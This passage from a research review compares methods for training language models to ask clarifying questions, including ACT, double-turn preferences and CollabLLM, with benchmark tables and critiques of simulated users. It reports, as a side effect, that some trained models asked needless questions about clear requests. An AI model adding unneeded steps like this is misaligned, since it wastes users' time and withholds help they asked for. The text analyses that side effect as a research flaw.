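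ACT's lead over SFT in macro F1 shrinks from 13.2 points with 50 conversations to 3.7 with 100 and 2.7 with 250. SFT needs only about twice as much data as ACT to learn when to ask. It needs more data to learn what to do with the reply, and takes 250 conversations to match the post-clarification score that ACT reaches with 50.

In one logged conversation, a user asks for the total liabilities of a company called IMFT, and the table has figures for 2019 and 2018. The SFT model answers with the 2019 figure, $909. The ACT model asks which year the user means and, after the user replies 2018, correctly answers $1,305.

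Final answers improve much less than either of the other scores. With 50 conversations, ACT leads SFT by 0.6 points across all final answers, and the paper gives no margin of error, so that lead could be due to chance. Only about one turn in six needs a question, so any improvement on those turns has a limited effect on the overall score.

The post-clarification scores are also not quite a fair comparison. Each model's score covers only the conversations in which it asked for clarification, so the scores come from different sets of questions. The same kind of Gemini simulator also plays the user in both ACT's training and the test, which may account for some of the ACT model's lead over the SFT model, which wasn't trained with the simulator.

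### Why ordinary DPO did worse

With 50 and 100 conversations, DPO scored below SFT on every measure in the table. The DPO baseline used different pairs from ACT's, so this result isn't clear evidence against training on fixed pairs. Gemini Ultra wrote the baseline's winning replies and the smaller Gemini Pro wrote the losing ones, with no control over which action either took.

Gemini Ultra was a poor model to imitate. It wrote the winning replies when prompted with ten example conversations. With that kind of prompt, it had a macro F1 of 49.4 on PACIFIC, close to the score for never asking. Many of the "winning" replies to ambiguous questions were therefore probably guesses. This can't be the full explanation, because the same method slightly outscored SFT on macro F1 with 250 conversations.

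The ICLR version replaces this baseline with pairs from two other sets of models. It also tests DPO on ACT's own starting pairs, and several reduced versions of ACT. These are the results with 50 conversations:

| Training | Macro F1 | Post-clarification F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| DPO, Gemini Pro preferred to Gemini Flash | 75.5 | 30.8 |
| DPO, Claude Sonnet preferred to Claude Haiku | 74.8 | 31.9 |
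| DPO on ACT's starting pairs | 74.8 | 40.5 |
| IRPO | 67.7 | 34.4 |
| ACT with random actions | 63.2 | 32.8 |
| ACT without simulated conversations | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| Full ACT | 82.2 | 57.2 |

All three of these DPO variants beat SFT at choosing when to ask, so fixed pairs aren't always worse. But the two that used other models' replies lost that advantage with 250 conversations, scoring 65.6 and 82.8 against 86.9 for SFT.

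DPO on fixed pairs still did worse than SFT at answering after a clarifying question, in all but one comparison across both versions of the paper and all amounts of data. A likely reason is that SFT directly raises the probability of correct answers, whereas DPO can lower its loss without doing so.

### Why the model's own replies matter

Suppose the current model answers "$3,419" half the time and would write Gemini's losing reply once in a million attempts. The DPO loss depends only on ratios, so halving either probability lowers it by the same amount. But only halving the probability of "$3,419" affects what a user sees. Replies sampled from the current model are ones it is likely to give, so training on them corrects mistakes it actually makes.

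The example exaggerates the difference. The model uses the same weights to produce both replies, so making one guess less likely usually makes similar guesses less likely too. That is presumably why DPO on ACT's fixed pairs still improved macro F1.

The ablations support the explanation. Adding the model's own replies to ACT's starting pairs raised macro F1 from 74.8 to 81.4 and post-clarification F1 from 40.5 to 50.1. Simulating how the conversations continued then added only 0.8 points to macro F1, but 7.1 to post-clarification F1. The model therefore learns when to ask mostly from the action labels and sampled replies, while the simulated conversations mainly teach it to use the user's answers.

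Sampling the model's own replies isn't enough without action labels. Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization (IRPO), a variant of DPO designed for reasoning tasks, trains on sampled replies but doesn't check which action they take. With 50 conversations, its macro F1 was slightly lower than SFT's. ACT did even worse when the team picked the winning and losing actions at random.

Research on DPO in general gives mixed support to the idea that a model should learn from its own replies. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) finds that a model's own replies help mostly on tasks with right and wrong answers, which describes PACIFIC well. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports that two instruction-tuned models learned more from their own replies than from other models' replies, but that a Mistral model with little instruction tuning did better with replies from a much stronger model. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*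 (2025) concludes that the mismatch between a model and its training replies may not be the main factor. Zephyr was already instruction-tuned, so ACT's result fits the pattern in *InCo-DPO*, but it may not hold for every model or task.

ACT also helped models without chat training, though they remained well behind Zephyr. With 50 conversations, it raised Mistral 7B's macro F1 from 57.7 under SFT to 75.7, and Gemma 2B's from 57.7 to 62.7. Mistral's post-clarification F1 rose only from 27.7 to 31.9, whereas Zephyr scored 43.5 with SFT alone. Zephyr's earlier training made more difference than ACT did to how well a model used the reply to its question.

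### Stories and database queries

The other two tests are Abg-CoQA, which has questions about short passages, and AmbigSQL, which has requests for database queries.

*Abg-CoQA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) contains 8,615 questions, 994 of which crowdworkers marked as ambiguous. One passage describes Meryl Streep playing a Danish woman in *Out of Africa*. When the user asks "What did she do?", the clarifying question is whether "she" means Streep or her character. To find more ambiguous cases, the researchers showed the workers only the last turn or two of each conversation, so some questions may be unclear only because the earlier turns are missing.

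Chen and colleagues made AmbigSQL from Spider, a standard set of database requests. Gemini Ultra rewrote each clear request as a vague one and supplied a clarifying question. For example, "How many singers do we have?" became "Tell me about the singers." AmbigSQL contains both versions, so exactly half of its requests are ambiguous. Gemini Ultra wrote the correct query for 31.2% of the vague requests, and for 77.0% when it also saw the clarifying question and the reply.

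In this table, the outcome is how similar the final answer is to the correct one for Abg-CoQA, and the percentage of queries that return the correct result for AmbigSQL:

| Dataset | Conversations | Macro F1, SFT | Macro F1, ACT | Outcome, SFT | Outcome, ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abg-CoQA | 50 | 44.6 | 52.3 | 64.2 | 68.8 |
| Abg-CoQA | 100 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 69.4 | 71.4 |
| Abg-CoQA | 250 | 53.5 | 53.3 | 66.2 | 75.1 |
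| AmbigSQL | 50 | 77.4 | 80.7 | 21.9 | 43.6 |
| AmbigSQL | 100 | 97.2 | 99.3 | 43.3 | 48.0 |
| AmbigSQL | 250 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 51.0 | 52.3 |

On Abg-CoQA, a model that never asked would have a macro F1 of about 47, so neither method taught the model much about when to ask. The labels are probably the main problem. When two workers judged the same 68 questions, their agreement on which were ambiguous was only 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two people who checked PACIFIC's conversations reached 0.62. ACT's final answers on Abg-CoQA were still better than SFT's, by 8.9 points with 250 conversations, but they didn't beat the best prompted model, Gemini Ultra, which scored 77.5 with ten examples.

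AmbigSQL has the opposite problem. After training on 100 conversations, SFT picks the right action 97% of the time, probably because one model wrote all the vague requests to a few easily recognised patterns. ACT's big advantage there is in query quality with 50 conversations, and that advantage has nearly disappeared by 250. With all 14,000 training conversations, SFT reached 63.1%, well above the best score for ACT, which Chen and colleagues did not test on the full set. They expect this result and recommend ACT when data is scarce.

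Even with little data, other methods beat ACT on some measures. With 50 AmbigSQL conversations, IRPO chose the right action 91% of the time, compared with 81% for ACT, although far fewer of IRPO's queries were correct. DPO trained on pairs from the two Claude models scored slightly higher than ACT on queries written after a clarifying question, 41.2% to 38.1%.

### Labels, actions and older models

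ACT needs every training turn labelled with the right action, but people don't have to supply the labels. In one test, Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled the assistant's replies in PACIFIC and agreed with the human labels 98.5% of the time. When trained on 50 conversations, ACT had a macro F1 of 80.1 with Gemini's labels and 82.2 with the human labels.

Gemini only had to recognise whether an existing reply was a question or an answer, which is much simpler than judging whether the request was ambiguous. The annotators had already judged that when they wrote the conversations. ACT would work less well on ordinary chat logs, where assistants often guess instead of asking, because it would treat those guesses as the preferred replies. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the questions in their data come at the right time, and suggest first filtering real logs by how satisfied users seem.

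Having only two actions also rules out some good replies. For the table question, an assistant could write "$3,419 million in leases and $6,726 million in loans". Giving both figures this briefly is probably better than asking, but ACT would classify the reply as ANSWER and make it the losing reply in the pair. Chen and colleagues say the method can be extended to more actions, but they tested only these two. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), which also uses PACIFIC, lets the model give several answers. It keeps only questions where a language model's judgment of ambiguity matches the human label.

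The label also doesn't reflect how well the model can use a reply. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CLEAT* that the value of the same question can change during training, as the model gets better at using the answer or at managing without it. ACT's label for a turn stays the same throughout training, and ACT penalizes asking only when the label is ANSWER.

The scoring of final answers is imperfect too. In one PACIFIC conversation, a user asks for the net profit or loss after tax, and the table covers more than one year. The ACT model asks which year, the user answers 2019, and the model gives the figure from the table, $(9,819). The test counts this as wrong because the expected answer is the rounded figure in the accompanying text, $(9.8) million.

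ACT's scores are best read as showing what worked on a small model from 2023. The strongest systems in the comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were both from 2024 and were sometimes better than ACT at choosing when to ask. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given ten example conversations and told to reason first, had a macro F1 of 86.3 on PACIFIC, compared with 82.2 for ACT trained on 50 conversations. But Gemini's answers after asking scored only 19.2. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), a later paper on reinforcement learning, quotes ACT's published scores for context and notes that ACT's training code isn't fully available.

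Su and Healey's more recent test on PACIFIC suggests that using the reply is still the harder part, and that more training data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Adding turns written by GPT-4o to the training conversations helped only modestly, and adding written-out reasoning sometimes made the models worse. Their test is also stricter than ACT's. The simulated user gives the missing detail only if the model's question matches the annotator's, and otherwise replies "irrelevant", so a model that asks at the right moment but about the wrong thing doesn't get the detail it needs.

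## Double-turn preferences: judging a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang and colleagues do not need ACT's labels, which mark whether the model should ask or answer at each turn. Instead, they continue the conversation from each candidate reply, check whether the user ends up with the right answer, and rank the replies by the result. They call these rankings double-turn preferences because each one depends on the model's next reply as well as its first. The method is meant to correct a bias towards guessing that they suspect in ordinary annotation.

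### The football query

The paper's example is "Who is the highest paid football player?" In May 2024, GPT-4 answered with Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, who play soccer. Gemini named Joe Burrow, an American football quarterback, and neither model asked which sport the user meant.

The conference poster by Zhang and colleagues works through the query with three users, two who mean soccer and one who means American football. It compares four possible replies:

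| Reply | What happens next | Users satisfied, judging the reply alone | Users satisfied, judging the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Cristiano Ronaldo" | The conversation ends | 2 | 2 |
| B: "Joe Burrow" | The conversation ends | 1 | 1 |
| C: Asks which kind of football | Each user names a sport and gets the right player | 0 | 3 |
| D: Asks about a time period | Everyone says "currently" and gets Ronaldo | 0 | 2 |

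Annotators who judge only the immediate reply prefer A, because neither question satisfies any user by itself. If they also see the final answer, they prefer C, and they rank question D below A because D satisfies the same two users but takes an extra exchange.

### From scores to preference pairs

A reply's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they expected:

score = users who get their expected answer / all users

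In one of the paper's logged test conversations, three users ask "When did the queen became queen of england?", but one means Victoria, one Elizabeth II and one Anne. The model asks which queen they mean, then gives the expected dates for Victoria and Elizabeth but not for Anne, so its question scores 2/3, or 0.67. A direct answer with Elizabeth's date would suit one user and score 0.33.

Suppose the model also considers asking whether the user wants the exact date or just the year, and then gives everyone Elizabeth's date. That question scores 0.33 too, and ties go to the direct answer. The three replies produce three preference pairs:

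| Winner | Loser | What the pair teaches |
|---|---|---|
| "Which queen?" (0.67) | Elizabeth's date (0.33) | Ask when it helps |
| "Which queen?" (0.67) | "Exact date or year?" (0.33) | Ask the more useful question |
| Elizabeth's date (0.33) | "Exact date or year?" (0.33) | Don't ask if the question changes nothing |

DPO then trains the model on the pairs.

The same rule discourages needless questions. If a query has one right answer and the model knows it, the direct answer gets the highest possible score, 1, and wins every pair it appears in. But if the model's direct answer is wrong and a question leads to the right one, the question wins even though the query was clear. The model therefore learns to ask whenever asking improves its answer, whether or not the query is ambiguous.

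Favouring the direct answer in a tie is like setting the penalty for asking, c, just above zero. If a direct answer suits nine users out of ten and a question leads to the right answer for all ten, asking scores 1.0 before the penalty and answering directly scores 0.9. With c at 0.15, the score for asking falls to 0.85, so the model should answer directly.

The method also favours asking because it simulates one user for each distinct answer in the dataset, however many people would want that answer. In the Portland example, Oregon and Maine would get one user each whether 60% or 98% of people meant Oregon. In Zhang and Choi's trivia experiment, clarification helped GPT-3 much less once common readings counted for more, which suggests that this weighting matters. Real annotators would restore some of it, since more of them would have the common reading in mind.

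### Building the training data

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on questions written by GPT-4. GPT-4 receives a query and a list of possible answers, and writes a question that would distinguish between them, along with a user reply corresponding to each answer. For the query "where were the olympic games held in greece", with Olympia and Athens as the possible answers, the question is whether the user means the ancient or the modern Games.

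The lists of answers come from two sources, each supplying 4,400 queries. One is AmbigQA, a set of real Google queries for which annotators wrote down every interpretation they could find, along with its answer. The other is Llama 2 7B, which produces 20 answers to each query, some of them duplicates. The team drops a query if none of its sampled answers is right.

The model's own samples worked slightly better than the human lists, although the test uses human lists. After the full training, they scored 2.4 F1 points higher for Llama 2, 0.6 higher for Gemma and 1.5 higher for Llama 3. One likely reason is that the samples show where a model is unsure, which may not be where people see an ambiguity. Combining both sources did best, but it also doubled the amount of data.

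Zhang and colleagues fine-tune separate copies of each base model, one to ask questions, one to answer once the user has replied, and one to play the user. Because the answering model is separate, any difference in final answers between two question-asking models comes from their questions.

For the DPO stage, the question model writes six candidate questions for each query. In the version that can also answer directly, another model adds one direct answer. The simulated users reply to each question, the answering model responds, and the scores are used to choose the preference pairs. This stage has about 20,000 examples, according to the poster.

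The small fine-tuned simulator plays the user in training, and GPT-4 plays the user in testing. This keeps costs down and prevents the model from adapting to the simulator used to test it, a problem that may have inflated ACT's scores. GPT-4 is given the query, the model's question and the answer the user expects, and must reply without revealing that answer. If it can't produce a suitable reply, or its reply contains the answer, the conversation counts as a failure for that user.

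A real assistant would normally use one model for both asking and answering. Merging the two lowered F1 by 1.2 to 5.9 points, depending on the base model and the type of query.

### Results on AmbigQA

Of the 1,960 test queries, 1,172 are ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 answers each, and 788 have a single answer. F1 compares the final answers with the full list of expected ones. In the queen example, asking leads to two right answers out of three, for an F1 of 0.67. Giving one correct answer directly covers only a third of the list, for an F1 of 0.5.

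The main comparison is between two models that always ask. Both start from the same fine-tuned model and use DPO on the same pairs of questions, and only the labels differ. The single-turn labels come from Starling, a reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. These are the F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Base model | Direct answer | Asks, SFT only | Asks, single-turn labels | Asks, double-turn labels | Gain over single-turn |
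|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.1 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 | 5.6 |

The "5% improvement" reported in the abstract is in percentage points. In relative terms, the scores rose by 15% to 18%. The paper reports identical direct-answer scores for Llama 2 and Gemma on every type of query, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

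Single-turn labels helped Llama 2 but made little difference to Gemma and slightly lowered Llama 3's score, which is evidence that they are poor at picking out useful questions. Starling only compared questions with other questions, so these results don't show whether single-turn labels favour guesses. Double-turn labels also use the dataset's correct answers, which Starling isn't given, so the gain may not come entirely from looking one exchange ahead.

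### Hints from the simulated user

Double-turn labels helped most on the queries that needed no clarification:

| Base model | Ambiguous queries, single-turn → double-turn | Gain | Queries with one answer, single-turn → double-turn | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.7 → 28.2 | 2.5 | 31.0 → 38.3 | 7.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 25.7 → 28.6 | 2.9 | 33.9 → 40.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.7 → 31.7 | 5.0 | 36.2 → 42.9 | 6.7 |

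Judging by the logged conversations, clarifying questions may have helped the models in Zhang and colleagues' study because the simulated user knew the answer and gave hints. Zhang and colleagues conclude instead that such questions help models find correct answers in general.

In one conversation, the user asks when the *Sea of Monsters* film came out. The model asks whether the user means the 2013 or the 2022 release, and the user picks 2013. The model then gives the right date in August 2013, whereas its direct answer was a date in 2010. In another conversation, the user asks who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2014, and the model asks which individual or organization won it. The user says "The individuals who won". The model then names both winners, Kailash Satyarthi and Malala Yousafzai, whereas its direct answer named only Satyarthi.

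A person who wanted to know these things couldn't give such replies. The rule against revealing the answer still allows these replies, because it only excludes those that contain the whole answer.

Training may even encourage the model to ask for hints. The simulator used in training also knows the answer, and the training queries come from NQ-Open, a large set of Google queries in which only about 10% have more than one recorded answer. Each of the other queries has just one simulated user, so there is no disagreement between users to resolve. For those queries, one clarifying question can outscore another only if the user's reply helps the model find the recorded answer.

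*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* offers a rough check, because its simulated user receives the intended reading of the query but not the answer. When the researchers made Gemma 2 9B ask a question every time, its F1 on AmbigQA rose from 14.3 to 16.3 for ambiguous queries but fell from 35.6 to 31.9 for unambiguous ones. The check is only rough because that model had no training in asking good questions and the researchers had filtered the dataset. Still, we would expect this result if hints explain much of the gain on unambiguous queries. The gains of 2.5 to 5 points on ambiguous queries are probably a better guide to what double-turn labels achieve, although hints could affect those too.

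Simulated users can be too helpful even when they don't know the answer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) finds that they put more specific information in their messages than people do, which creates an "easy mode" for the assistant. Still, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports that strategies learned from imperfect simulated users carried over to real people. But the participants answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, an effect the researchers' model of user impatience wasn't designed to capture.

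### Deciding when to ask

The models in the main comparison ask about everything. The version that can also answer directly asked about 56% to 62% of queries, and its scores were much lower:

| Base model | Average model turns | F1 | F1 of the model that always asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.56 | 24.3 | 32.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 1.61 | 24.6 | 33.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.57 | 29.1 | 36.5 |

A model that always asks takes two turns, one for the question and one for the answer. Llama 2 skipped the question on 44% of queries and lost 8.5 points overall, or about 19 points per skipped question. The equivalent losses were about 24 points for Gemma and 17 for Llama 3. If both versions ask equally good questions, skipping was worthwhile only for users who would accept a loss of roughly 20 points or more to avoid a question. The hints inflate the 20-point figure because they make asking look more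 valuable than it is.

Zhang and colleagues also measure how often the model correctly decides whether to ask or answer. They count answering as correct if the query has one reading and the model's direct answer is right, and asking as correct otherwise. Their ICLR abstract reports a 3% improvement over existing methods, also in percentage points. Llama 3 made the right decision 59.2% of the time and Gemma 64.1%. Choosing at random, with the same share of direct answers, gave 55.6% and 60.0%.

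This measure strongly favours asking. About 40% of the test queries have only one reading, and the models answer just 25% to 31% of those correctly. Answering directly is therefore the right decision for only about 10% to 12% of all queries, and a model that always asked would score almost 90%. Llama 3 and Gemma always asked under one of the rival methods, a prompt that tells the model to check for ambiguity first. The paper calls that behaviour degenerate and gives the method no score for those two models.

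The trained models were barely better than chance at telling ambiguous queries from clear ones. Llama 3 got 54.0% right, compared with 51.1% for random choice, and Gemma got 54.3%, compared with 52.1%. A separate classifier trained on ambiguity labels did slightly worse than the trained Llama 3 and slightly better than the trained Gemma.

Some of AmbigQA's labels are also doubtful. For the question about when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the annotators listed two answers, "29 August 1949" and "7:00 a.m". *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* reports implausible readings in the dataset too.

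Newer models rarely ask clarifying questions on AmbigQA unless specially trained to. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, found that GPT-5.4 asked on 5.1% of the ambiguous queries and GLM-5 on 0.9%. They then trained two open models on vague requests from a commercial assistant, with a reward that depends partly on the final answer a question leads to. Neither model was trained on AmbigQA, but Gemma3-27B went from asking on 1.1% of the ambiguous queries to 34.4%, and Qwen3.5-27B from 1.1% to 16.3%.

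Those models ask more often, but they aren't much better at choosing when to ask. The scores in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* imply that 64% of the AmbigQA queries Gemma asked about were ambiguous, as were 68% of those Qwen asked about. Nearly 60% of all the queries in the set are ambiguous, so picking queries to ask about at random would have done almost as well.

### One question, short answers and the cost of real annotators

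The method allows only one question per conversation. That works for AmbigQA, where a query is usually ambiguous in just one way. It is less suited to tasks such as product search, where three models tested by Ta and colleagues averaged between 2.1 and 2.9 questioning turns.

Double-turn labels would undervalue the first of several useful questions. Suppose a user wants a cheap weekend in Portland, Maine, but mentions neither the state nor the budget. The model sensibly asks which Portland the user means, but if it then has to write the itinerary, it may choose expensive hotels, and the question scores 0. A label based on more of the conversation could give the question some credit.

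Scoring is easy on AmbigQA because the answers are only a few words long and the training score checks for an exact match, but the score can still be wrong. In the queen example, the model's date for Anne was 8 March 1702, when she became queen of England. The dataset expects 1 May 1707, when the union with Scotland made her queen of Great Britain. An itinerary or a long program has no single correct wording, so someone would have to judge whether it gave the user what they wanted.

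Like ACT, the method does not let the model hedge by giving one answer that covers several readings. In the football example, a sentence naming both Ronaldo and Burrow would satisfy all three users without a question. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that future systems combine clarifying questions with such answers.

They present double-turn labelling as something human annotators could do, but it would be expensive. With six candidate questions and three annotators, the annotators would have to type 18 replies and read 18 final answers for each query. In ordinary labelling, one person reads the candidates and ranks them.

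Recruiting suitable annotators would also be hard. If they all use their own reading of the query, they may miss rarer readings. If the researchers assign each of them an expected answer, they have to reply to clarifying questions about niche topics they may know nothing about. People who ask a factual question in real life usually don't know the answer, so they could tell whether the final reply was about the right sport, but not whether it named the right player.

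## CollabLLM: rewarding a reply for the rest of the conversation

Double-turn preferences cover only one exchange after a reply, so they suit trivia better than a blog post, where a good question may not help until several exchanges later. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) simulates several ways the conversation could continue after a reply, scores each whole conversation and averages the scores. The scores also account for the user's time and effort. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, according to Microsoft's *CollabLLM* post.

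### The multiturn-aware reward

Wu and colleagues call this average the multiturn-aware reward (MR). For a reply m to a user with a particular goal, it is

MR(m) = average of R over the simulated continuations

R = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

R covers the earlier turns, the reply m and the simulated turns after it. It has three parts:

- Task success compares the latest answer with a reference solution, or checks it by running tests on a program.
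- The token count covers what the user has to read and write, and λ sets the price. For code and maths λ is 0.0005, so a thousand tokens cost half a point. For documents, which are longer, it is 0.0001. The penalty never exceeds 1.
- Interactivity is a language model's rating of how engaging the assistant is, from 0 to 1. The judge's instructions give top marks to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions".

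Suppose a user asks for a weekend in Portland and means Maine, and λ is 0.0005. The model considers an itinerary for Oregon and the question "Oregon or Maine?", with three simulated continuations of each. The scores here are invented:

| Reply | What happens next | Success | Token cost | Interactivity | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itinerary | The user corrects it and the second plan is right (1,400 tokens) | 1 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
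| Itinerary | The same, with a longer second plan (1,600 tokens) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Itinerary | The second plan keeps an Oregon hotel (1,400 tokens) | 0 | 0.70 | 0.5 | −0.20 |
| Question | The user says Maine and the plan is right (800 tokens) | 1 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 1.60 |
| Question | The same | 1 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 1.60 |
| Question | The user says Maine but the plan has a mistake (800 tokens) | 0 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

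The itinerary averages 0.43 and the question 1.27, so training favours the question.

If the user does mean Oregon, the itinerary is right the first time, uses 700 tokens and scores 1 − 0.35 + 0.5 = 1.15, which is still less than the 1.27 for asking. Without the interactivity rating, the itinerary would score 0.65 and asking would score 0.27. Guessing would then average 0.36 if 60% of users meant Oregon, so it would be the better policy. With these numbers, asking is the better choice only because of the interactivity rating, which can turn the penalty c into a bonus in the rule for when to ask.

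The rating is also a poor guide to which question to ask. *Ask to Be Sure* (2026), a paper on recommending films, compares two replies to the same request for a comedy. Their scores on a CollabLLM-style interactivity rating were close, at 0.9 and 0.8, although one reduced the model's uncertainty more than twice as much as the other. Task success should correct for some of this, since a useless question leads to a worse result.

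One of CollabLLM's logged conversations illustrates the benefit of looking ahead. A simulated user wants a Python function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model writes code at once and assumes the user also wants to convert everything to lower case and drop common words. The user objects, but the final code still fails. The trained model first asks which word-splitting tool to use and how to handle errors, and its final code passes every test.

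Wu and colleagues then scored the two opening replies in several ways. A judge rated the draft higher for immediate helpfulness. Both replies scored 0 on task success alone, because the draft was wrong and the question contained no code. The multiturn-aware reward was much higher for the question, especially when it covered the next two or three exchanges.

### From scores to training

The reward needs no human labels for when to ask, so Wu and colleagues could use it to generate training data. GPT-4o played the assistant, writing several candidate replies at each turn, and GPT-4o-mini played the user. The highest-scoring reply was added to the conversation, the simulated user responded, and the process repeated. For each of three tasks, this produced 500 conversations of about five exchanges each.

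The team trained four versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the SFT version on the highest-scoring replies and the offline DPO version on pairs of a higher- and a lower-scoring reply. They trained the other two on-policy, using the simulation to score the model's own replies. One started from the SFT version and used PPO, the reinforcement learning method from which GRPO derives. The other started from the offline DPO version and used new pairs.

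Running every simulated conversation to its end would take a lot of compute, so Wu and colleagues stop after two exchanges and use three continuations per candidate reply. Each candidate needs up to six simulated user messages and six model replies, plus the scoring. With three exchanges, it would need up to nine of each.

On the document task, CollabLLM compared rewards that looked one, two or three exchanges ahead with rewards for the immediate reply alone. Looking ahead gave better documents, shorter conversations and higher interactivity, and looking further ahead generally helped. CollabLLM used two exchanges as a compromise between quality and computation. One of the immediate rewards had the same three parts as R and still did worse, which is good evidence that simulating the later exchanges itself helps.

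### Documents, code and maths

For the document task, the simulated user has one of 100 articles from the website Medium as its goal, and the score measures how closely the final document's wording matches that article. The coding task uses 600 programming problems, and the maths task uses 200 problems from the hardest level of a standard set. Wu and colleagues compared the trained models with the original Llama and with the same model under a prompt that told it to ask clarifying questions:

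| Task and measure | Untrained | Prompted to ask | SFT | PPO | Offline DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: match with the article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 35.2 | 38.5 | 36.4 | 36.8 |
| Documents: thousands of tokens | 2.49 | 2.18 | 2.21 | 2.00 | 2.15 | 2.00 |
| Documents: interactivity | 46.0 | 62.0 | 68.0 | 78.0 | 82.0 | 92.0 |
| Code: programs that pass, % | 9.3 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 14.0 | 12.3 | 13.0 |
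| Code: thousands of tokens | 1.59 | 1.51 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.31 |
| Code: interactivity | 22.0 | 33.7 | 42.0 | 40.7 | 46.7 | 52.0 |
| Maths: correct answers, % | 11.0 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 16.5 |
| Maths: thousands of tokens | 3.40 | 2.90 | 2.88 | 2.59 | 2.40 | 2.37 |
| Maths: interactivity | 44.0 | 46.0 | 58.0 | 52.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 |

The abstract reports 18.5% higher task performance, which is the average relative gain of online DPO over the prompted model. The absolute gains are 1.8 points on documents, 2.0 on code and 4.0 on maths. The maths gain equals eight problems out of 200, and the table gives no margins of error, so that gain could be due to chance. But all the trained versions beat the prompted model on all three tasks, which makes it less likely that the whole pattern is due to chance.

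Interactivity rose much more, by 46.3% on average, though this is less impressive because training rewarded it. Conversations also became 13.3% shorter. On maths, every version averaged more than 2,000 tokens, the point at which the length penalty reaches its limit, so extra length at the end of a typical conversation did not increase the penalty.

GPT-4o-mini simulated the user in both training and testing, so we can't tell from these scores whether the model learned to help people or to work with GPT-4o-mini. Unlike most people who ask for help with a blog post, the simulated user also has a finished article that it can steer the assistant towards.

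### Asking outside the training tasks

Wu and colleagues took the model they had trained on code and tested it on Abg-CoQA, the set of questions about short passages that Chen and colleagues also used. The model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, while GPT-4o asked on 15%. But the trained model also asked on 28% of the clear questions, up from 10%.

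Only about 12% of the questions in the full dataset are ambiguous, so the second figure matters more in practice. With that mix, roughly four out of five of the model's clarifying questions would be about requests that annotators considered clear. The annotators often disagreed about which questions were ambiguous, so the true share of needless questions is uncertain.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same side effect in another model. Its developers trained the model with a simulated user on tasks that sometimes required follow-up questions, and it then began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations. They reduced the problem by adding penalties for needless follow-ups and for asking for clarification instead of answering.

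### The study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. Each participant wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of three anonymous assistants: the untrained Llama, the prompted Llama or CollabLLM. Participants first chose a topic from a list and made notes on at least six planning questions. They then had at least eight exchanges with the assistant, rating it after every three. Afterwards, they rated the document and the whole interaction from 1 to 10.

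Of the people who used CollabLLM, 56.9% rated their document "very good" (9–10), compared with 39.3% for the untrained model, and 63.8% found the assistant highly engaging, compared with 42.6%. They took 10.4% less time than people who used the untrained model and 15.6% less than those who used the prompted one, which often asked unnecessary questions. One participant liked being made to think of new things, while another complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

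According to the abstract, CollabLLM increased user satisfaction by 17.6%. This figure appears to be the percentage-point difference in how often the document received top marks (56.9% versus 39.3%), not the increase in the average rating. The percentages are consistent with groups of 58 and 61 people. With groups that small, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 18 points, so the true difference could be close to zero. The evidence on engagement is slightly stronger.

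The study is better evidence than any simulated test that people can benefit from this training. It doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from looking ahead, because neither of the other assistants had any of the training. GPT-4o wrote the replies in CollabLLM's initial training data, so some of the improvement may come from imitating a stronger model.

The set-up also made questions unusually easy to answer. Participants had just written planning notes and had been told to make a genuine effort, for example by answering the assistant's questions. Someone who wants a quick draft may have no notes and may leave after the first question. Participants couldn't leave before the eighth exchange without abandoning the paid task, so the time saved is weak evidence about people who would normally stop after two exchanges. The study didn't cover code, maths or quick factual requests.

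### How simulated users differ from real ones

To make the simulated user realistic, CollabLLM prompts GPT-4o-mini to be vague at first, minimise effort and occasionally misspell words or give wrong information. Several comparisons with real users suggest that prompts of this kind don't make simulated users realistic enough.

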